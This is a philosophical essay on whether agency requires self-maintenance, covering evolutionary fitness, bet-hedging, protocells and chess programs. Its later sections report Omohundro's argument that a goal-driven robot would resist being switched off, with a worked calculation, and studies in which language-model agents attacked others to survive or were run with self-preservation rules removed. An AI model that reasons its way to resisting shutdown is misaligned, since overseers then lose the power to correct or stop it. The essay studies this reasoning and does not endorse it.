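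In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) treat survival as a means to acting rather than the goal of it. Their agent tries to keep its future actions, and the states they lead to, as varied as possible. It avoids death because a dead agent can do only one thing, so death has a value of zero. They compared it with an agent whose goal was to obtain food, in a simulated building of four rooms that each had a food source, and adjusted the food-seeking agent so that both survived equally long. The variety-seeking agent quickly filled the space, moving around far more than it needed to eat. Since two agents can survive equally well while pursuing different goals, we can't infer which goal an agent has from its survival.

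An agent would also take different risks under the two views. Suppose it can stay in a safe cell where it can only sit still, or live in a room where nine actions are always available but it has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step. An agent that maximizes its lifetime stays in the cell. A variety-seeking agent that counts only the variety of its actions assigns the cell a value of zero, the same as death. It values each step in the room at ln 9, or about 2.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the room is worth 2.2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 20, so this agent chooses the room. Few animals seem likely to behave like either agent.

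Iwanir and colleagues found that worms had mostly consistent preferences among smells and salts, even though reaching one rather than another gave them no food. A theory based on survival therefore leaves a lot out, because the worms' own chances of surviving in the dish can't explain their preferences. A more promising explanation is that some of these chemicals signalled food to the worms' ancestors.

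## Reproduction and natural selection as the source of goals

If a worm likes a smell because that smell led its ancestors to food, its preference comes from natural selection. Natural selection favors survival only as far as it leads to descendants. Many evolutionary biologists therefore take an organism's overall goal to be fitness, a measure of expected reproductive success. On this view, staying alive is one means to that goal, like finding food or attracting a mate. Okasha quotes the biologist D. A. Roff, who wrote that "the primary goal of any organism is to reproduce".

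The same behaviour usually promotes both survival and fitness. The overnight forager, for example, can't breed in the spring if it starves in the winter. To find out whether an organism's choices serve survival or fitness, we need cases in which reproducing kills the organism.

### Salmon and honeybees

Pacific salmon swim up a river, spawn once and die soon afterwards. Suppose that a salmon at the river mouth could live for another two years if it stayed at sea. It should stay if its utility is its expected lifetime, but salmon swim upriver, as they should if their utility is the number of their offspring. The salmon's utility therefore can't be survival, but it may still be a decision-theoretic agent, because this behaviour can satisfy all the axioms.

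A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her sting in its skin and dies of the injury. Stinging therefore doesn't help her survive, and because she rarely has offspring, her own reproduction doesn't explain it either. Biologists explain it by inclusive fitness, which also counts the extra offspring an organism helps its relatives produce, weighted by how closely related they are. In most animals, full siblings are as closely related as parents and offspring, so an animal that gives up one future offspring to let its parents raise three more increases its inclusive fitness. Relatedness among honeybees is more complicated, but a worker gives up very little reproduction by dying, and she may save a colony of relatives.

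Someone who derives goals from self-maintenance could deny that these animals spawn or sting as agents. But much of a salmon's body and behaviour serves spawning, so this answer would leave out a large part of what the salmon does.

*Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) gives a better answer. An organism replaces its materials and may change its shape completely, yet it remains one self-maintaining system because each stage passes its organization to the next through an unbroken material connection. A parent passes its organization to its offspring in the same way, since part of the parent's body becomes part of theirs. Saborido and colleagues conclude that parent and offspring together form one self-maintaining organization, and that whether we describe this organization or the single organism is only a matter of "zooming". Spawning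 then helps to maintain the longer-lasting organization. The book chapter *Toward Expanded Reproduction* (2026) similarly treats reproduction as the continuous rebuilding of biological organization.

Saborido and colleagues support this with a chemical argument. If a primitive cell's parts decay faster than it replaces them, it falls apart. If it replaces them faster than they decay, it grows and eventually divides. It can last without reproducing only if the two rates match exactly. Such cells therefore usually maintain themselves by reproducing.

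This explains how spawning can have a function, but it doesn't provide the right utilities. An organization that passes from parent to offspring continues whether there is one surviving offspring or a hundred. Suppose a fish can leave two surviving offspring for certain, or take an even chance of leaving ten or none. It should take the two if all that matters is whether its organization reaches the next generation, but it should gamble if the goal is to maximize the expected number of offspring, since the gamble yields five on average.

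The honeybee is harder to accommodate, because a worker without offspring has nobody to pass her organization on to. One could treat the colony as the self-maintaining system and the sting as one of its defences. *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* (Holt, 2020) examines a similar move for cells that kill themselves. The enzyme caspase-3 dismantles the cell that contains it, which can protect the body from a tumour. Saborido and colleagues defend the theory that a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains that part. Caspase-3 helps to maintain the body by destroying itself, so it never benefits from what it does. Holt adds that if the body's survival explains what caspase-3 is for, it is unclear why it shouldn't also explain what every other part of the cell is for.

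Some single-celled algae also kill themselves, although they aren't part of a body. Their deaths help neighbouring cells of the same kind and harm neighbours of a different strain, which suggests that the behaviour evolved because it benefits relatives. Holt recommends the philosopher Craig Delancey's theory, under which a part can also have a function because it helps to bring about other parts of the same type. A bee's sting has such a function because it protects a colony that will produce more bees with stings. But self-maintenance, which was supposed to explain how a system can have goals of its own, then no longer explains these cases.

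### Genes that pull in different directions

If fitness is the goal, we have to ask whose fitness it is. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha requires that an agent's traits serve a single overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose, and he compares this with human agency. A person's goals have to fit together reasonably well, and her actions have to further them, or we can no longer say what she is trying to do.

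A parasitic fluke can deprive an ant of unity of purpose by making it climb a blade of grass for the fluke's benefit. Genes within an animal's own body can have the same effect. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. A normal male might have ten offspring, five of them daughters who inherit his X chromosome. A male with the destructive X makes fewer working sperm and might have only eight offspring, but all eight are daughters who inherit it. He has two fewer offspring than the normal male but passes on three more copies of his X chromosome.

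The goal of having daughters would explain both the fly's mating and its destruction of sperm, but not traits that protect sperm with a Y chromosome. Selection favours genes for such protection if they are on a different chromosome from the gene that destroys sperm. Most of the fly's genes are, and they do better if it has ten offspring than if it has eight. In a fly with genes for both destruction and protection, one trait would prevent sons and another would promote them.

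Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that lack it. The gene could spread even though the mother loses offspring. Biologists could explain her behaviour by how it helps the gene spread, but not as her attempt to leave surviving offspring.

Such conflicts are common, but organisms have ways to limit them. For example, the process that makes eggs and sperm usually gives each of a parent's two gene copies an equal chance of being passed on, so most genes can leave more copies only by helping the whole body reproduce. Okasha thinks this is why biologists can usually treat an organism as an agent, and why doing so reveals something that a list of each trait's functions would not.

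In his review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert Wilson objects that if unity of purpose allows no exceptions, hardly any organism has it, and if it comes in degrees, it can't tell us when to stop treating the organism as the agent. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy from food) prevent the plant from making pollen. These genes are passed on through seeds and not through pollen, so they lose nothing when the plant makes none. Okasha says that male sterility is a goal of those genes and not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant puts up with it instead, as a person might put up with a bad habit.

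### Gardner's test

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that Okasha spends too much effort on whether it is accurate to describe organisms as agents. Scientists constantly use false descriptions, such as models of rabbit populations that allow fractions of a rabbit. Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, thinks the question is whether treating organisms as agents helps produce testable predictions.

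According to Gardner, biologists often predict a trait by working out its best value, and a value can be best only in relation to some goal. They needn't believe that any real trait has reached that value. They can use evolutionary theory to decide which agent and which goal to assume. He thinks a theorem about natural selection that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 is important mainly because it identifies the organism as the agent and its fitness as the goal, or its inclusive fitness if relatives interact.

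More than one choice of agent can pass this test. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as maximizing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the whole body's response to infection. The cells of a body are genetically identical, so both descriptions yield the same predictions, and Gardner considers them equally valid.

Gardner's test can help answer Wilson's question about the plants. If the mitochondrial genes are the agents, we should expect genes in the cell nucleus, which do travel in pollen, to evolve ways of restoring pollen production. The claim that the plant tolerates sterility gives us no particular prediction. But the test doesn't show that the genes or the plant really have goals. DiFrisco and Gawne also judge biological agency by what it contributes to research, and they reject it. However, they are arguing against the claim that organisms really are agents,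 while Gardner only needs to treat genes or organisms as if they were agents.

### Wet years and dry years

Even when the same traits would help all of an organism's genes spread, natural selection may not maximize the organism's own expected number of offspring. Suppose an annual plant comes in two types, and each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Type A leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and an average of 0.5 in a dry one, while type B leaves an average of 1.6 in any year. Type A averages 2.25 offspring over both kinds of year, so a plant that maximized its expected number of offspring would be type A.

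But growth compounds from year to year. Over one wet year and one dry year, A's numbers grow by a factor of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and B's by 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. This is equivalent to a factor of about 1.41 a year for A and 1.6 for B. After 20 years, half of them wet, a single A plant has 1,024 descendants and a single B plant has about 12,000.

Averaged over every possible sequence of weather, the A plant has about 11 million descendants after 20 years. A few unusually wet sequences account for most of this average. A is ahead of B only if at least 12 of the 20 years are wet, which has a probability of about 25 per cent. The probability that A is ahead falls to about 14 per cent after 100 years and continues towards zero.

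In general, if p(s) is the probability of a year of kind s, and r(s) is the average number of offspring that a type leaves in such a year, selection in a large population favours the type with the highest value of

Σ p(s) ln r(s).

This comes to about 0.35 for A and 0.47 for B. An observer could therefore describe a plant as maximizing expected utility, with utility defined as the logarithm of its number of offspring. This description holds only if bad luck strikes all the plants of a type at once.

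### Shared luck and separate luck

Now suppose that every year has the same weather, but each A seed has an even chance of landing on wet or dry ground. Each A plant faces the same odds as before. In a large population, however, about half of the A plants do well every year, so A reliably grows by a factor of 2.25 each year and outcompetes B. The right utility is now the number of a plant's own offspring rather than the logarithm of that number.

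The economist Arthur Robson distinguishes risks that the whole population shares from risks that fall on individuals separately. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), he shows that selection favours expected utility maximizers in a fixed environment, but in a varying one it favours organisms that are more averse to shared risks than to separate ones.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives an example of Robson's that shows how far this departs from expected utility theory. Under one option, a single coin toss decides whether everyone in the population leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. Under the other, a separate toss for each individual decides whether it leaves 8.5 or 1. Both options give an individual a one-half chance of 1 offspring, and the first gives 9 rather than 8.5 otherwise. An individual that wants more offspring should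 therefore prefer the first, as the independence axiom also requires. But a type that chooses the first option grows by a factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 a year, and a type that chooses the second grows by a factor of (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75, so selection favours the second.

Okasha explains that one can restore expected utility by redefining the individual's utility as its number of offspring divided by the population's average in the same year. Leaving 9 offspring is then worth little when everyone else also leaves 9.

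To illustrate this change, suppose a third type of plant produces seeds that each develop as A with probability 13/33, or about 39 per cent, and otherwise as B.

| Type | Offspring in a wet year | Offspring in a dry year | Average | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mixed | 2.55 | 1.17 | 1.86 | 1.72 |

The mixed type grows faster than either of the others, which biologists call bet-hedging. For an expected utility maximizer, tossing a coin between two options can never be better than both of them. In a population of the mixed type, if we measure reproductive success relative to the population's average in each kind of year, plants that develop as A and plants that develop as B both have an expected success equal to that average. An individual plant therefore gains nothing from being one rather than the other, though its lineage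 gains from producing both in the right proportions. The quantity that selection maximizes here is thus a property of the lineage.

An organism's relative number of offspring also depends on the rest of the population. A single A plant among B plants has an expected number of offspring 2.25/1.6, or about 1.4, times the average, even though B's lineage will almost certainly overtake A's. An organism that cared about its relative success would have to track how well the others were reproducing. Okasha thinks this is probably impossible for most organisms, and that evolution may therefore produce creatures that violate the axioms.

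The kind of shared risk may also matter. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly kill part of the population. In its model, the best rule for choosing includes an ordinary expected utility from the rate changes and a separate term from the disasters.

Some evidence suggests that animals violate Independence. Okasha cites experiments by Kagel, Battalio and Green in which rats violated it in much the same way as people. This fits the theory but doesn't show that shared risks in the rats' past caused the violations. Okasha leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular violations that economists have found.

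### A protocell with no ancestors

If natural selection is the source of goals, a system's goals depend on its history. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defends a historical account in which a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that made it persist or reproduce better than its rivals, in a population whose members affect one another's chances. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, instead define a part's function by what it now contributes to the system that maintains it.

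The two accounts disagree about a protocell that has just formed by chance. Suppose a droplet in a warm pool happened to enclose the right chemicals and now makes its own membrane and takes in food. On the organizational account, the membrane already has the function of holding the cell together, and a leak is a malfunction. On the historical account, the membrane has no function yet, because nothing about the protocell exists as a result of past success.

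Suppose the protocell then divides, and its descendants compete for food. Those with leaky membranes die out, and after some generations, holding the cell together becomes the membrane's function on the historical account as well. Yet one of these descendants could be identical to the first protocell, molecule for molecule, and it seems odd to say that only the descendant can malfunction.

An organism's evolutionary history is more useful for identifying its goals when it makes a mistake. Okasha mentions salmon whose home stream has dried up. Swimming towards the stream maintains neither the salmon nor its lineage. On the historical account, the salmon is still trying to reach a spawning ground, because the same behaviour took its ancestors to one. A theorist who considers only the salmon's present organization can say that the journey is useless, but will find it harder to say what the salmon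 is trying to do.

In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) objects that the organizational account also grants functions too freely. The smoking habit that sustains itself is one such case. Other critics say that the account becomes historical once it treats parents and offspring as a single system. Its defenders reply that it describes how parts depend on one another, and that who produced whom is irrelevant. The protocell gives them some support, since on their account it has functions before it has any offspring.

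Neither account gives the protocell a full set of preferences. Its organization determines what would destroy it, but not how much risk it should take for more food. Natural selection could determine this for its descendants, as it does for the plants, by favouring those that handle the risk best. How much risk it favours would depend on whether the pool dries up for all of them at once or food runs out for each separately.

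## Whether a system has to maintain itself to count as an agent

A protocell maintains itself but lacks a full set of preferences. A chess program is the other way round, since it ranks its moves but does nothing to keep itself in existence. Anyone who counts only the protocell as an agent can build an argument from the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed:

1. An agent acts on goals of its own.
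2. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure bears on whether the system continues to exist.
3. Only self-maintaining systems have goals of that kind.

It follows that only self-maintaining systems are agents. The argument is valid, but each premise is open to attack.

### Goals of its own

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which classifies artificial agents, counts an agent as autonomous if nobody keeps authority over what it does. Such an agent's goals "can have any origin", and an agent that still answers to someone is a different kind of agent. An employee who carries out a plan she had no part in making is surely acting, which suggests that the first premise is too strict. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that outside norms become a person's own once she adopts them and her success or failure affects her. They can't put much weight on a goal's origin anyway, because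 a bacterium inherits its organization from its parent cell. So the first premise is reasonable if "own" refers to the system's present relation to the goal, but the second premise then needs an account of that relation.

Some goals seem to conflict with the second premise. A woman who writes a will wants her money to reach her grandchildren, but whether it does can't affect her survival. Spawning salmon pursue a goal that kills them. A defender of the premise can widen "existence" to include a person's identity. *Transforming Agency* (2024), by Barandiaran and Almendros, describes a philosopher who works hard to write well because she sees herself as a philosopher, and explains such goals as ways of preserving an identity made up of habits. This accounts for the philosopher's goal, but the woman's identity also ends when she dies, so it doesn't explain how what happens to her money afterward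 could affect that identity. A weaker premise would require only that *some* of an agent's goals bear on its existence. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't explain what makes the other goals the agent's own.

In *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), García-Valdecasas objects that theories based on a system's organization can't identify what ultimately benefits from the system's behavior. When a bacterium finds sugar, for example, the cell lasts longer, but so do its lineage and perhaps its colony. Defenders can answer that any of these may be a self-maintaining system, and that anyone making a claim about goals has to say which one they mean. This answer is consistent, but anyone who accepts it has to give up on finding a single owner for each goal.

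The third premise is false as stated. Suppose the owner of a chess program deletes it the first time it loses. The program's continued existence then depends on its success, although it does nothing to maintain itself. The natural repair is to require that failure destroy the system through its own processes, as starvation destroys a cell, rather than through somebody's decision. This rules out the chess program, but many systems fall between these two cases. A newborn kitten, for example, dies of cold if its mother abandons it, and a company closes when its creditors lose patience.

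### Six cases

According to the argument, a system must maintain itself to be an agent. Whether self-maintenance is enough for agency and whether a system chooses consistently are separate questions. In the table, a system counts as choosing if what it does depends on the options it faces, and as choosing consistently if its choices fit a single ranking.

| System | Does it choose consistently? | Does it maintain itself? |
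|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | It has no options | Yes |
| Hurricane | It has no options | Yes, over warm water |
| Dormant spore | It has one choice, whether to germinate | Not while dormant |
| Chess program | Yes, apart from errors in its search | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, trivially | No |
| Company | Not always | Yes, through its members |

A candle flame comes close to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition. Its melting wax, burning and air current each depend on another of these processes, enable another, and would stop without the others. The flame also draws in air, which changes its exchange with its surroundings in a way that keeps it burning. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that an agent compensates for departures from its norm, whereas a flame short of wax burns lower and goes out. This is a good answer, but it means that self-maintenance without regulation isn't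 enough for agency.

Mossio and colleagues think that even a flame has norms, because it must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. But they deny that its parts have functions, since all the chemicals in it contribute to one overall pattern, whereas a cell makes distinct parts that contribute in different ways. García-Valdecasas takes such simple systems as evidence against the whole approach. He argues that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction makes more of the substance that speeds it up, meets the definition of self-production but has no purpose.

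A grass fire keeps itself going and passes a simple test of consistent choice, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. It spreads into dry grass sooner than into damp grass, and into damp grass sooner than into soaked grass. An experimenter who exposed pairs of patches to the fire and recorded which caught first would therefore find a transitive ranking.

Most writers are reluctant to call non-living systems agents, but Babcock and McShea are an exception. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they answer "emphatically yes" to the question of whether there are non-living agents, and give the hurricane as their example. In their theory, a system has a goal if something larger guides it onto a course from different starting points and back onto it after disturbances. It is an agent to the extent that the guidance comes from inside. Warm air rising from the ocean drives a hurricane from outside,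 but once the storm has an eye, its own rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

Babcock and McShea count a hurricane as an agent, but not because it maintains itself. Their theory also implies that a bacterium has more agency where there is no food gradient to guide it, even though it will starve there. They accept this because they think organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings. But a hurricane that drifts towards cold water doesn't turn back. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports a condition from the biologist Howard Pattee that would exclude it, which is that an agent must be able to select between alternatives. Both the bacterium and the hurricane maintain themselves, so Pattee's condition separates them by something close to choice.

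Some bacteria turn into spores when food runs out. A spore can last for years with almost no chemical activity, and it germinates when nutrients reach it. While dormant, it has hardly any running processes that could sustain one another, so it isn't an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. They say that life is sufficient for agency, but they mean living systems in conditions that require them to regulate their interactions. The spore still has one choice, whether to germinate. It makes that choice as a thermostat would, with sensors already in place, except that the bacterium built its own receptors before going dormant.

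A chess program that estimates its chances from each position and picks the move with the highest expected score is a very clear case of a decision-theoretic agent, but people supply its electricity and repair its computer. A defender of the criterion can't deny that the program is an agent on the grounds that it chooses badly. They have to say that winning is the programmer's goal, which relies on the second premise.

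An ordinary thermostat has only two outputs, so its choices can't form a cycle, and it would last just as well in a cold room. But suppose someone installs it in a mountain hut, where its battery fails if the temperature drops below freezing. The battery powers the switch, the switch controls the heater, and the heater keeps the battery working. Each process depends on another and enables another, and each would stop in isolation. The thermostat also adjusts the heating in a way that keeps these processes going, so it seems to meet the 2009 definition as worded.

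A thermostat seems unlikely to become an agent when someone moves it to a hut. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude the thermostat by requiring a system to produce its own parts, as a cell does. But that requirement would also exclude patterns of brain activity and social habits, which don't produce parts the way a cell's chemistry does, and they deliberately define self-maintenance broadly enough to include these.

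**Company.** A company uses its income to pay the people who earn that income, and replaces those who leave. Tomczyk argues that groups can meet all three conditions without being alive, because their members are alive. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* also applies this kind of theory to groups. But if a company's directors decide by majority vote, its choices can form a cycle even when each director's ranking is consistent, as a group of worms' choices could. So a company can maintain itself and still violate transitivity, which the chess program satisfies without maintaining itself.

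Companies also cast doubt on the second premise. Some exist only to complete one project, such as a bridge, and dissolve when it is finished, so achieving their main goal ends their existence. One could attribute that goal to the shareholders instead, but one could say the same of many companies that last for centuries.

### Survival as a means and as a source

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue in the opposite direction, from goals to survival. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess while switched off, so it will try to avoid being switched off.

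Suppose the robot expects to win 500 more games if it stays on. A 10 per cent risk that someone unplugs it tomorrow lowers its expected total by 50 wins, so it should be willing to give up as many as 50 wins to remove the risk, even though survival is not in its utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls preventing the unplugging an "instrumental subgoal", a goal that a system pursues only for the sake of another.

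Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities it searches. This is right about an ordinary chess program, which searches only board positions and cannot represent being switched off. But it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument about a robot that can predict what people will do to it.

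Omohundro argues that self-preservation follows from having a goal, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a system has goals because it has to maintain itself. Ordinary behaviour often doesn't show which account applies, because both kinds of system seek energy when they run low. A robot may return to its charger so that it can play more chess, while a bacterium that swims towards sugar is renewing the organization from which, in Barandiaran and colleagues' view, its goals arise.

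It is easier to tell whether a system values survival for its own sake from its unusual choices. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a hypothetical case in which the weaker of two artificial systems with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger can take over. A chess robot that cared only about how many games *somebody* won would give its parts to a better player. One that cared only about its own wins would refuse, as would one that valued survival for its own sake. A choice between destruction and permanent storage in a safe place with no chess could distinguish these last two. The robot that cared only about its own wins would be indifferent, since it would win nothing either way, while the other would prefer storage.

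A system's choices can show whether survival is a means or an end for it, but not where its goals come from. An engineer could build a robot whose only goal was to stay switched on, and it would prefer storage to destruction even though the engineer had chosen that goal. A salmon comes from a long line of self-maintaining organisms, yet it swims upriver to spawn and then dies. The claim that self-maintenance is the *source* of a system's goals concerns what makes those goals its own, and no pattern of choices could prove or refute it.

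### Language models that can run out of money

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues, have become a test case for these ideas. *Transforming Agency* applies the 2009 conditions to them and concludes that they aren't agents. It isn't clear whether the individual would be the trained network, the text passing through it or the computer underneath. The standards of success come from the training procedure, and the model doesn't break down if it fails to meet them. A model also runs only when someone prompts it, though Barandiaran and Almendros concede that adding memory, planning and tools makes it more of a source of its own activity. They also accept that anyone who thinks the mind works by drawing inferences from representations will find it hard to deny that these models are agents.

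In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control characters in a simulated world. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a character with no energy dies. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but didn't mention survival as a goal. In one experiment, two characters with 20 units each stood side by side with no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with only six trials per condition.

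In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the models to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but it complied in only a third of trials when the path led through lethal poison. This fits the view of survival as a means, because a character that dies can't fetch the treasure. The attacks are harder to explain this way, since nobody had given the models a task. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival habits from their training text, and the effect of the word "game" supports this. But a character's death doesn't harm the model that controls it, so these goals fail the second premise however strongly the model pursues them.

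In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to make failure matter more. They gave six language-model agents permanent memories, internet access and a budget, and treated running out of money as death. Every use of the model cost money. The agents could rewrite the files that described them and, later, choose how often to wake up, which affected how fast they spent.

With a starting balance of $600, none of the agents earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. After about twelve weeks, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5. The agents had also become much more active without prompting, but this was after the researchers had removed a rule against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes to the instructions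 from behaviour that arose by itself.

Masumori and colleagues don't claim that the agents achieved organizational closure. The budget makes the agents more like a chess program whose owner deletes it for losing than like a starving cell, because people decide what happens when the money runs out, and in this case they decided to pay. Masumori and colleagues also observe that a model that handles assigned problems well is much worse at finding and solving problems to keep itself going. A system can therefore be much better at choosing than at maintaining itself.

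Other recent work on language models largely ignores self-maintenance. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that use a language model to form plans from stored beliefs and desires, and doesn't require them to sustain themselves. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't agents, because their words get their meaning from people and because picking a word at random isn't making a choice. Both reasons would apply equally to a model that sustained itself.

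### The positions that remain

Barandiaran and colleagues still hold that self-maintenance is necessary, as does Tomczyk, who lets a group meet the requirement through its living members. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require it, but add anticipation. In a recent defence of the self-maintenance requirement, Barandiaran points out that a whispered order carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people moving, while pushing them would take at least a billion joules. He thinks the difference shows that agents respond to reasons and supply the force themselves. But a thermostat's small current can also release a lot of heat from a boiler, so we can't use the difference in energy to tell an agent from a switch.

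Samir Okasha's distinction between senses of "agent" supports the more tolerant view that self-maintaining agency is one kind among several. The chess program is then a rational agent and the protocell an autonomous one, and neither is a defective example of the other. This view fits the six cases best because it doesn't require the two properties to occur together. However, applying a theorem about one kind of agent to the other requires a further argument.

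One could also treat self-maintenance only as evidence of agency. If almost any goal gives a system a reason to survive, then a system that works hard to survive is somewhat more likely to have goals. Omohundro's argument supports this inference, though he reasons in the other direction, from goals to survival. Masumori and Ikegami come close to making the inference when they treat their models' behaviour as a sign of survival instincts. The evidence is weak unless the system finds new ways to survive when the old ones fail, since flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going.

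Others consider self-maintenance irrelevant to agency. Babcock and McShea look for internal control, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Tomczyk describes a philosophical tradition, associated with Donald Davidson, that requires beliefs, desires and a grasp of language. According to Tomczyk, Dennett considers it pointless to ask whether a system is *really* autonomous. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move can accept this view, but a biologist who wants to know why a leaking membrane is bad for a cell can't, because the answer depends on what keeps the cell in existence.
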